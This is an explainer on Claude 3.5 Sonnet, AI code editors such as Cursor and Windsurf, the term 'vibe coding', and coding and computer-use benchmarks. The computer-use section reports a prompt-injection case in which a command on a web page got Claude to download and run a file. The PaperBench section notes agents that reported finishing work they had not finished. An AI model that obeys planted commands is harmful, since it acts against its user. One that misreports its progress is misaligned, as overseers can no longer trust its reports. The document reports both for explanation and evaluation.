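# Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cursor and vibe coding, 2024 to 2025

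## Terms and events, from code completion to vibe coding

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2024 and upgraded that October. It scored at or near the top of published programming tests when it came out, and many programmers used it in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, or in Cursor's rival Windsurf. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described working with Cursor and Sonnet by asking for changes in plain English and accepting the resulting code without reading it. He called this "vibe coding". The phrase soon spread well beyond programmers, and its meaning changed as it spread.

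### Three ways to add a phone number to a form

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, including source code, until it can estimate which word or fragment is likely to come next in any passage. To write, the program picks a likely one, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Further training makes it follow a question with an answer and a request for code with code.

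This has two consequences for programming. First, the model can draw only on its training and the passage it is given, which programmers call its context. Second, it produces only text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so a person or another piece of software has to transfer its output to wherever the code is stored. Much of the change in AI programming between 2021 and 2025 was in whether a person or software did this.

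A website's sign-up form asks for a name and an email address, and the owner wants to add a phone number. For this small job, a developer has to change the page that shows the form, the server code that checks what a visitor typed, and the database table that stores it. The developer probably also has to update a test, which is a short program that signs up a made-up visitor and checks that the sign-up worked.

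With code completion, which GitHub Copilot popularized from 2021, the developer opens the page's file and starts typing the line for the new box. The editor shows a likely ending in grey, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. The developer still has to know which other files need changing and go to each one. The code is easy to read because it arrives a line or so at a time.

Chat windows came next, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The developer copies the page's code into the chat, asks for a phone field, and pastes the block of code that comes back into the file. If the site then crashes, the developer pastes the error message into the chat and tries the next answer. The pieces of code are bigger than before, but the developer has to copy everything by hand, and the model has only what the developer pastes in. If the developer didn't include the database file, the model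 will guess the new column's name.

With an agent, the developer no longer has to copy code between the model and the project. *A complete Agentic Engineering glossary* (Ricciuti, 2026) defines an agent as a program that calls a language model in a loop and can act on things like files, the web and the command line. Suppose the developer types one sentence asking for a phone number on the sign-up form. The software around the model, called its scaffold or "harness", sends the model that sentence and a list of the available tools. The model first outputs a request to search the project for the form. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A few rounds later, the model has produced edits to all three files and a command to run the tests. One test fails because the made-up visitor has no phone number. The scaffold adds the failure message to the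 context, the model outputs a correction, the tests pass and the loop stops.

In *Writing about Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Willison (2026) identifies the ability to run code as the defining feature of a coding agent, because an agent that can run its own code can also test and revise it without a person directing each turn. Older tools remained available after agents arrived, and one editor could offer them alongside agents.

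The agent usually ends by giving the developer a diff, a display of the lines it proposes to add and remove. Reading the diff is now a separate chore that comes after the work seems finished. The diff may run to hundreds of lines, and the developer can skip reading it by clicking a button.

### Dates

- **20 June 2024:** Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June model).
- **22 October 2024:** Anthropic releases an upgrade under the same name (the October model), along with a trial version of computer use, in which the model operates a computer from screenshots.
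- **November 2024:** The company Codeium launches Windsurf, a code editor with an agent built in.
- **2 February 2025:** Karpathy posts about "vibe coding".
- **July 2025:** Windsurf breaks up, with its leaders going to Google and the rest of the business to the AI company Cognition.

### What Karpathy said he did

Karpathy is a co-founder of OpenAI and used to lead AI work at Tesla. *Word* (O'Toole, 2025), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, preserves his post with its timestamp. Some accounts date the post to 6 February, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog. Karpathy was using Composer, Cursor's tool for making changes across a project, with Sonnet as the model. He gave no version number, but it was presumably the October model, since Anthropic did not release Claude 3.7 Sonnet until later that month.

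He spoke his requests into a dictation program, so he hardly touched the keyboard. He asked for changes as small as halving the padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the setting. He pressed "Accept All" every time and had stopped reading the diffs. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back without comment, which usually fixed it. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he understood, and he would have needed to spend a good while with it to catch up.

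Done this way, the phone number job ends when the box appears on the page. The developer won't know whether the server rejects a number with letters in it, or whether the database saves the number at all, without trying it.

In the same post, Karpathy wrote that vibe coding was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and that it "mostly works". In the spring he went further and built MenuGen, a product the public could pay for, which takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates a picture of each dish. Cursor and Claude wrote all of the code, and Karpathy, who had little experience of web development, did not really know how it worked. He wrote in *Vibe coding MenuGen* that the first version came together so fast that he felt 80% done when he was closer to 20%. Claude kept writing calls to outside services in forms that those services had since dropped, including about a thousand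 lines for the login system. He spent most of his time in browser tabs, copying keys and settings between services that the model could not access.

In MenuGen, Claude's code matched each payment to a user by email address. Because people often pay with one address and log in with another, some customers would have paid and received nothing. Karpathy noticed the mistake and told Claude to use account IDs, but someone unfamiliar with how such systems fail would quite likely have missed it. Karpathy concluded that vibe coding a full web app was possible, messy and "not a good idea for anything of actual importance".

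### How the word widened

According to Free Malaysia Today's *Does ‘vibe coding’ make everyone a programmer?* (2025), the term “vibe coding” stayed within the AI community until Kevin Roose used it in a *New York Times* column on 27 February 2025. Roose opened by saying that he was not a coder and could not write a line of Python. He had nevertheless made a podcast summarizer, a site that worked out whether furniture would fit in his car, and an app that suggested a school lunch from the contents of his fridge. He wrote that readers needed only an idea and a little patience to do the same. The *Irish Times* reprinted the column a week later as *Not a Coder?* (2025).

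Karpathy chose not to read the code, whereas Roose couldn't read it. Roose's version therefore extended "vibe coding" to people who couldn't read code, but left the practice much as Karpathy had described it. The meaning changed more when people began using the term for professionals who had an AI write their code and then checked it.

Dictionaries defined vibe coding differently during 2025. Merriam-Webster's slang entry *vibe coding*, from March, says the coder works "in a somewhat careless fashion" and does not need to understand the result. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025), from September, does not mention carelessness and refers only to focusing on what the program should do over the details of its code. Collins made the term its word of the year in November. The BBC's *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* (2025) explained it as making an app or website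 by describing it to an AI, and presented it as something for people who had never learnt to code.

### Should the word cover code that somebody has read?

Willison argued most strongly for the narrow meaning, in which vibe coding is building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a developer has reviewed and tested the code and could explain it to a colleague, he considers it ordinary software development, even if a model wrote the code. His own rule for serious work, set out in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025), is to commit no code that he couldn't explain to somebody else.

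Willison (2025) worried that loose use of the term would give a false picture of what careful programmers could do with these tools. He also liked vibe coding and didn't want the term to become an insult. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments. One, which he called close to a perfect example, tidies up broken data files for display. He never looked at its code, and the worst a bug could do was show him some badly formatted text. He listed things for beginners to check first: whether a bug could hurt anyone, whether the program handles passwords or private data, and whether it could run up a bill. This advice is only useful if "vibe coding" means using code without reading it, because a developer who has read and understood the program needs a different list.

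The wide meaning also has no obvious limit. In May 2025, Willison asked whether it would count as vibe coding if an editor completed a single line, or if he pasted in a three-line function from ChatGPT. On the widest reading both would count, so the term would cover the phone number job however the developer does it.

The case for the wide meaning starts from usage, because people who hear a phrase guess what it means and use it accordingly, and few go back to the original post. Willison's *Semantic Diffusion* (2025), published on 23 March, complained that he was losing the effort to preserve the original meaning, and borrowed the programmer Martin Fowler's term for a definition that weakens as it spreads. By June, writing about a different term, Willison (2025) had concluded that the meanings people infer are the ones that stick.

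Karpathy's own practice is a better argument for a broader definition than popularity is. Replying to Willison that March, he said that definitions would take time to settle, and that in practice he rarely went "full out". More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. If the man who coined the term usually worked somewhere in the middle, a definition limited to the extreme leaves out most of what people were doing. Even MenuGen is hard to classify, since he was attentive enough to catch the payment mistake.

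Kim and Yegge (2025), two experienced engineers, went further and applied the term to professional work in *Vibe Coding*, subtitled "Building Production-Grade Software With GenAI, Chat, Agents, and Beyond". They see the change as developers describing what they want in conversation and the system building it, and they argue that this can happen at production scale without a loss of engineering quality. Willison (2025) objected that the subtitle described exactly what vibe coding is not. He had the same complaint about a forthcoming book by the engineer Addy Osmani, which had a new title, *Beyond Vibe Coding*, by September.

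Most people now use "vibe coding" in its wide sense, which covers both code that programmers check and code that nobody reads. This makes it easy to apply findings about one to the other. A study of professionals who check every diff doesn't show what happens to unchecked code, and a security hole in a beginner's unread app is weak evidence about those professionals.

### Agentic engineering

On 4 February 2026, a year after his original post on vibe coding, Karpathy wrote that "agentic engineering" was his favorite name for how professionals now worked with agents. gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints the post, in which he called the original a throwaway tweet. He recalled that in early 2025 models were weak enough that vibe coding was mostly for fun projects and demos, and it "almost worked". Since then, working through agents had increasingly become the default for professionals,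 with more oversight and scrutiny. He chose "agentic" because developers now write almost none of the code directly and instead supervise agents that do, and "engineering" to stress that this takes expertise, which a person can learn and get better at.

Willison had already tried the name "vibe engineering", partly because he enjoyed the clash between the two words. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, thought an executive whose payment system was at stake would not take that name seriously, and backed Karpathy's term. In Osmani's account, the developer writes a plan before prompting, gives the agent a well-defined piece of it, reviews the result as strictly as a colleague's work, and tests heavily. The developer also doesn't commit code they can't explain, which was Willison's rule from the year before.

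Karpathy distinguished vibe coding from agentic engineering by the developer's responsibility, not by the tool. The same agent, running the same model, can add the phone number either way. Vibe coding raises the floor, as Karpathy (2026) put it in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, because it lets anyone make software. Agentic engineering keeps the quality standard of professional software, and the developer is still responsible for security holes.

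Karpathy didn't say that the developer must read every line, an omission that has become more important as the models have improved. In the same conversation, he said that in December 2025 the newest models' code kept coming out fine, and he could no longer remember when he had last corrected it. Willison had a similar experience and found it upsetting. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production systems. He compared this to relying on another team's service in a large company without reading its code until something breaks. But he noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no reputation to lose, as a human team does. Each time unread code turns out to be right, he becomes a little more likely to trust code that is wrong.

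## Benchmark tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and computer use

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet model released in June 2024 was a size smaller than Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, but it beat Opus on a wide range of tests and ran twice as fast. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output. The October model kept the same price, speed and name. In code, the two models' identifiers differed only in the release date at the end. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, called the naming absurd. A score credited to "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" can therefore be from either model.

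In June, Anthropic's main evidence on agentic coding was an internal test. The model received an open-source project, some tools, and a plain-English description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Claude 3 Opus solved 38% of the problems, and the June model solved 64%. The October model solved 78%, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. Outsiders couldn't inspect the problems or try rival models on them. With the October release, Anthropic also reported scores on a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

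### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each of the benchmark's 500 problems starts from a real issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub that a programmer has since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, taken from the pull request that originally fixed the issue, fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks whether the patch broke something else. If any test in either group fails, the problem counts as unsolved. The agent can't see the tests while it works, and nobody reads the patch to grade it.

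If the benchmark included the phone number task, the grader might sign up a fictional visitor with a phone number, check that the number was saved in the database, and rerun the existing tests for names and email addresses. A patch that met these checks would pass even if it were three times longer than necessary.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included some problems that no one could solve from the issue alone. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. This version mostly tests small fixes to 12 popular Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, notes that nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. OpenAI's reviewers guessed that an engineer who knew the code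 would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the problems and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three to take more than four hours.

### Anthropic's scaffold and a twelve-step fix

Anthropic kept its scaffold small and left most decisions to the model. It gave the model a prompt that suggested a way of working, a tool for running commands on the command line, and a tool for viewing, creating and editing files.

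To edit a file, the model had to supply the exact text to remove and its replacement. The tool made the swap only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file. If the model tried to change a length limit of 50, for example, and both the name box and the email box had that limit, the tool would return an error and the model would have to try again with more of the surrounding code. Anthropic tried several editing methods and found this one the most reliable. It also required full file paths, because models lost track of where they were after moving between folders.

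Anthropic published the record of a typical run. The issue included instructions for reproducing the bug. The model listed the project's files, wrote a short script that followed those instructions, and ran it. The bug appeared, so the model changed the source code and ran the script again to check whether the bug was gone. After 12 steps it submitted the patch, which passed the hidden tests.

Many successful runs were much longer, with hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens, and some continued until they filled the model's 200,000-token context. Anthropic's staff noticed that the October model corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions where the older models had repeated the same mistake. But a test script written by the model itself can miss problems. The model often finished as though it had succeeded and then failed the hidden tests, sometimes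 because it had fixed a symptom rather than the cause and sometimes because a reasonable fix didn't match what the tests required.

### The size of the lead

Anthropic used this scaffold for all its own models. The previous best score is from the benchmark's public leaderboard on the day of the October release.

| System | Anthropic's internal test | SWE-bench Verified | Problems solved, of 500 |
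|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% | 111 |
| June model | 64% | 33.4% | 167 |
| Previous best on the leaderboard | – | 45.2% | 226 |
| October model | 78% | 49.0% | 245 |

A different 500 problems of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The usual estimate of this sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For the October model, this is √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way.

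If the results are treated as independent samples, the October model's gain of 15.6 points over the June model, with a margin of error of 6.0, is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over the previous best is 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 6.2, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. Because both systems attempted the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would be more precise and might show that the 19-problem lead was not due to chance.

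Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. Brand and Denain cite a case in which the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 23% to 33.2% with a different scaffold. A gap of 3.8 points between two companies' systems could easily come from such a difference. This is less of a concern when comparing Anthropic's own models, although Anthropic had designed the scaffold with the October model in mind, which may have widened the gain a little.

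People who chatted with both models saw a much smaller difference. In Anthropic's comparison, raters preferred the October model's coding 52% of the time, where 50% would be a tie, and its work with documents 61% of the time. On HumanEval, an older test of short Python exercises, the score rose only from 92.0% to 93.7%. The October model seems to have improved mainly at working in a loop with tools, so a programmer pasting code from a chat window had less to gain from the upgrade than one using an agent.

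Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead had ended by February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 62.3%. A year later the best score was 80.9%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.5% in June 2026, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki that took the figure from Anthropic's documentation.

### Tests by governments and by a competitor

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had access to the October model before its release and compared it with the June model in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November 2024. On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, such as repairing broken servers and debugging small code libraries, the October model succeeded 66% of the time, the June model 64% and GPT-4o 48%.

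Despite that near-tie, the two models' scores differed widely on individual tasks. The October model scored 95% at debugging libraries, up from 60% for the June model, but only 20% at building an imitation of a web service, down from 50%, though both tasks were attempted very few times. The American institute set nine tasks in which an agent had to improve a machine-learning program. On a scale where 100% matched the best human result, the October model averaged 57% and the June model 46%, but US AISI (2024) found that the difference was not statistically significant. Both Sonnets scored higher than GPT-4o in these tests. The results don't confirm an improvement from June to October as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified, but with so few tasks, the tests could have missed one.

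In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the October model on much longer tasks. They gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and up to 12 hours per paper to rebuild the experiments from scratch. They worked with the papers' authors to write marking schemes totalling 8,316 items, and a language model did the marking. The October model came first with 21.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. The researchers had wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's usage limits kept them from finishing the runs.

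The result is more credible because a competitor published it. The October model won partly because every other model frequently stopped early, reporting that it had finished or was stuck. The researchers then removed the option of stopping and changed the prompts so that the agents worked piece by piece. With these changes, o1 rose to 24.4% and the October model fell to 16.1%, so the ranking depended on the scaffold. Neither model came close to skilled people. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%.

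### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

On SWE-bench Verified a patch only has to pass tests, but in a real project a maintainer also reviews it and may reject it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in March 2026. It hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The automated grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The patches came from five models, including the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not the October version.

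The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so some of their refusals must reflect taste or changing standards. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

Even after that correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem.

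If the October model's patches had fared like the average, maintainers would have merged about 120 of its 245 solutions, or about a quarter of the benchmark. This is a rough extrapolation, since even for the June model the maintainers reviewed only 30 passing patches. The agents also had one attempt each and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch and a programmer working in Cursor can ask for another try. METR accordingly doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, but the 49% score still overstates the share of issues the October model finished to a professional standard.

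### Tests that fail correct patches

The benchmark's faults can also make a model look worse than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark.

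The most common flaw was that tests required details that weren't in the issue. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". The issue doesn't give that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. Other tests checked work that the issue didn't describe. One issue described a single missing answer in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three issues together, and the tests checked all three.

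Other estimates are lower. Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best agents could solve and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They extended that rate to other hard problems and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark, or 25 to 50 problems, is flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the grader and found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 issue in 27.

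METR's figure conflicts with OpenAI's less than it appears to. OpenAI counted problems whose tests or descriptions could cause a good patch to fail, whereas METR counted only good patches that had actually failed. A flawed test therefore didn't add to METR's count if the patch was wrong anyway. METR's sample also had just 27 issues, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI and Epoch AI do disagree about how many problems are flawed. OpenAI's count is probably better for the hardest problems, because it examined more of them with more reviewers.

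The dispute has limited consequences for the October model, whose 49% score was at most ten points too low as a measure of passing fair tests. If it failed all 82 of the problems that OpenAI faulted, it solved 245 of the other 418, or 59%. The same calculation with Epoch AI's estimate gives 52% to 54%. METR's review suggests a larger correction downwards if the score is used to estimate how much of the code was ready to merge.

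OpenAI's second complaint was that the problems and their answers had been in models' training data. The 95.5% score from June 2026 makes this hard to dismiss, because a model at that level must have passed around 60 of the 82 faulty problems. Either those problems were less broken than the engineers thought, or the model had information that the issue didn't contain. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had such information, since each could reproduce details of some original fixes from memory.

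OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way. Some of the fixes may well have been in the October model's training data, which ran to April 2024, because they had been public for years by then. But the June model's data ended in the same month, so newer data can't explain why the October model solved 78 more problems.

### Computer use

Before computer use, a model could operate a program only through a tool built for that purpose. The beta released in October 2024 let Claude 3.5 Sonnet work from screenshots instead.

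The developer provides the computer, preferably a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. To fill in a sign-up form, for example, the scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model outputs an action, such as a click 400 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top, where the phone number box is. The scaffold performs the click, takes another screenshot and calls the model again. The model might then output the digits to type.

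The hard part of computer use was locating the right point on the screen. Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training Claude to count pixels, using a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and no internet access. The company was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

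Claude's computer use was slow and unreliable. The model saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them. It also had trouble scrolling and dragging. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations, Claude once clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, losing the footage, and another time left a coding task to look through photos of Yellowstone National Park. In Willison's tests, it searched his blog for pelicans successfully on the first attempt but failed at Sudoku.

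OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web software, is a better measure. In Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the October model completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. This lead is well outside the margin of error, unlike the narrow lead in coding. When the limit was raised from 15 steps to 50, the model completed 22.0% of all tasks but only 10.9% of those involving several programs. According to *OSWorld* (2024), computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks.

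A model that reads web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes a command into a page or an image and the model may follow it instead of the user's request. Anthropic warned about this on launch day and advised developers to keep the model away from sensitive data, restrict which sites it could reach, and have a person confirm important actions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon showed that a simple request on a web page could get Claude to download and run a file. Anthropic has since trained its models to resist such commands and added software that scans screenshots for them, but its later documentation still carries the warning.

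Anthropic classed the October model, including computer use, at AI Safety Level 2, which meant that it needed no stronger safeguards than those already in place under the company's policy for catastrophic risks. Anthropic reasoned that computer use mostly gave the model a new way to apply skills it already had, and that it was better to introduce the ability and discover its problems while models were weak than to introduce it in a more dangerous model. The classification was Anthropic's own, and it covered catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, not everyday risks to users such as an agent opening a harmful web page.

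AI agents have since scored higher than the students. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) ranked an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first in August 2026, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, working from screenshots without extra tools, scored 86.0% with up to 100 steps per task. Scores are lower on OSWorld 2.0, a separate test. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit, on a modified version of the tasks, but at 41.7% when a task has to be completely right.

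## How Cursor and Windsurf worked, grew and changed hands

Many programmers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a scaffold built by a company other than Anthropic. Anysphere, a San Francisco start-up, built one into its editor, Cursor, and Codeium built another into Windsurf. Both editors are forks of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), meaning that each company copied VS Code's open-source code and added AI features. Developers could switch from VS Code and keep their shortcuts and most of their add-ons.

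### One request through Cursor

When a developer opens the sign-up project in Cursor and asks for a phone number field, the model doesn't yet have the project's code, so Cursor has to choose which parts to send.

Cursor indexes the project in advance. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Cursor*, its servers cut each file into chunks and turn every chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. A database run by an outside supplier stores the embeddings, along with line numbers and a scrambled version of each file's path. The editor also computes a short fingerprint of every file. According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of its security page, the software compares fingerprints every ten minutes and uploads only the files that have changed.

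When the request comes in, Cursor computes an embedding for it too, and the database finds the nearest matches. A request about phone numbers should match the code that checks email addresses, even if the word "phone" appears nowhere in the project. The server returns the paths and line numbers, and the editor reads those lines from the developer's own disk and sends them to the server. Cursor therefore doesn't need to keep the code of customers who turn on its privacy mode, about half of its users, but it does keep the embeddings. This reminded Willison of research on recovering text from embeddings, and Cursor accepts that someone who broke into the database could learn things about a customer's code.

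Cursor's server then writes the prompt, typically from the matching lines, recently viewed files and the conversation so far, and sends it to the company that runs the chosen model. Even developers who pay for their own model access have to go through Cursor's servers, because those servers write the prompt. In May 2024, before Sonnet came out, Cursor's *Privacy Mode* page listed OpenAI as the recipient and put the amount of code sent at roughly 10 to 300 lines. Cursor made Claude 3.5 Sonnet its default model on 23 July, according to its *Copilot++ Chunked Streaming (beta), Composer improvements* (2024).

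The model's answer may contain only the new lines and a rough indication of where they go, so something still has to merge them into the file to produce a diff. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were slow and unreliable at large edits, so Cursor trained a separate model just for this job and called it "fast apply". Fireworks AI, which ran the model for Cursor, described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

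Fast apply rewrites the file with the change included. Generating a long file one token at a time would be slow, but if the file has 300 lines and the phone field adds four, nearly all of the output is already in the old file. Cursor therefore gives the model the old text as a guess. The model checks many guessed tokens at once, keeps them up to the first one that differs from what it would have written, and generates normally from there. Fireworks reported about 1,000 tokens per second, around 13 times the speed of the same base model without this technique. At that speed, a 300-line file would take a few seconds.

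Cursor can then compare the old and new files and show the differences in the editor. The developer accepts or rejects them, and Karpathy pressed "Accept All" at this step.

### From Composer to an agent by default

In July 2024, Cursor introduced Composer, an experimental way to edit several files at once, hidden behind a settings menu (*Changelog*). On 24 November, it added an "early version" of an agent that could choose its own context and use the command line (*New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages*, 2024). The agent was still one option among several when Karpathy posted about vibe coding on 2 February 2025, and it became the default on 19 February (*Agent is ready and UI refresh*, 2025).

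For the phone number job, the agent could now search again if the first results missed the database file, and run the tests after editing. Version 0.44, which came out that winter, let it read error messages and fix the problems they reported. The agent also saved its changes to disk automatically, so new code could be in the project before the developer had looked at the diff. With a setting Cursor named "Yolo Mode", the agent ran commands without asking first.

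The agent still stopped after 25 tool calls until the developer pressed "continue", which Cursor counted as a new request. Developers paid a flat monthly price for a number of requests, and one request could now cover anything from a single answer to 25 tool calls.

### How Windsurf's Cascade differed

Codeium released Windsurf on 13 November 2024, eleven days before Cursor had an agent. Windsurf's agent, Cascade, was in the side panel where other editors had a chat window. Codeium had removed chat because it reasoned that an agent could do everything chat could and more. Cognition's *Windsurf Launch* (2024), a post that Codeium wrote and its later owner now hosts, lists tools for searching, editing files and running code.

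The main difference was that Cascade tracked the developer's actions. If the developer added a phone field to the page by hand and then opened the server file, Cascade had both actions in its context and could infer the next step without a full explanation. Codeium compared this to a colleague looking over one's shoulder. It didn't publish details of how it selected and compressed this record, and admitted that giving the model too much of it was as bad as giving it too little.

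Cascade's search also worked differently. Codeium argued that embeddings lose detail and turn up more false matches as a project grows, and that each false match then misleads the model. Its tool, Riptide, used a specially trained language model to rate how relevant each snippet was to the request, running thousands of these ratings at once on hundreds of processors. In Cognition's *Innovation, not Productivity*, Codeium claimed a 300% improvement in accuracy over the best embedding search, but the post gives no test that an outsider could repeat.

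Windsurf put a bar at the bottom of the editor that took developers from one proposed change to the next, across files, with buttons to accept or reject each. This made the changes easier to review, but developers could still accept them without checking.

### Cursor's revenue and valuations

The usual measure of Cursor's growth is annualized revenue (ARR), the current month's subscription revenue multiplied by twelve. Most of the early figures are estimates by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra's *Cursor at $100M ARR* (Asplund) puts ARR at $100 million around the turn of 2025, and its *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* gives figures for November 2024 and April 2025. The June 2025 figure comes from press reports repeated in SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere raises $900M for its AI-powered Cursor code editor* (2025). Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced the last figure in November 2025,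 along with a valuation of $29.3 billion.

| Date | ARR | Months per doubling since the row above | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | – | – |
| June 2024 | $19 million | 1.4 | $400 million |
| November 2024 | $65 million | 2.8 | – |
| January 2025 | $100 million | 3.2 | $2.5 billion |
| April 2025 | $200 million | 3.0 | – |
| June 2025 | $500 million | 1.5 | $9.9 billion |
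| November 2025 | $1 billion | 5 | $29.3 billion |

In June 2025, TechCrunch quoted an unnamed source who said that Cursor's ARR was doubling about every two months. The doubling time is the number of months divided by log₂ of the growth factor. This gives 5 ÷ log₂(5), or 2.2 months, for January to June, and almost exactly two months for the end of 2023 to June 2025, so the claim was fair at the time. The single rows are too rough to rely on, since moving one date by a month can change the result by half. But growth clearly slowed after June. At the old pace, ARR would have been close to $3 billion by November.

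Walker (2025) uses the word "revenue" in *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years*, but at this rate of growth the difference between ARR and actual sales is large. Linear interpolation between the points in the table gives sales of roughly $410 million from January to November 2025, well under half of the $1 billion in the title.

Articles that call Cursor the fastest company to reach $100 million give the time as 12, 14 or 21 months because they use different start and end dates. Asplund counts 12 months, from $1 million of ARR to the end of 2024. The 14-month figure probably uses the same start but ends in February 2025, when Sacra published its estimate. The 21-month figure runs from Cursor's public launch in April 2023 to January 2025. Only the 12-month figure can be fairly compared with Sacra's figures for other companies, which also start at $1 million. The security firm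 Wiz took 18 months and the payroll firm Deel took 20.

Wiz reached that level with about 260 large customers. Cursor had around 360,000 customers, mostly individual developers paying $20 to $40 a month, and averaged $276 a year from each. Individual developers can sign up and cancel quickly, so estimating annual revenue by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve is riskier for Cursor than for Wiz.

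### Was it the model or the editor?

Cursor's makers gave Sonnet much of the credit. Michael Truell, a co-founder, recalled in Anthropic's *Q&A* that his staff compared the available models in their own tests, in daily use and in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. The results surprised them, and Truell called Sonnet 3.5 a "big jump". Anthropic had an interest in publishing this praise, but Cursor had made Sonnet its default within five weeks of the June release, before the interview took place. Codeium also wrote that it had needed a better general model before Cascade could work, and named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

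Benzinga's *Former Tesla Autopilot Head And Ex-OpenAI Researcher Says 'Programming Is Changing'* reports that in August 2024 Karpathy called using Cursor with Sonnet 3.5, in place of GitHub Copilot, "now a net win". Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so he had changed both the editor and the model, which makes it harder to attribute his praise to either one.

Before Sonnet, Cursor used OpenAI's models and grew from $1 million of ARR to about $19 million by June 2024. It never again grew as fast in percentage terms over a half-year, but it added more dollars in the second half of 2024, about $80 million of ARR compared with about $18 million in the first. Someone could reasonably credit the editor based on the percentage growth or the model based on the dollar growth.

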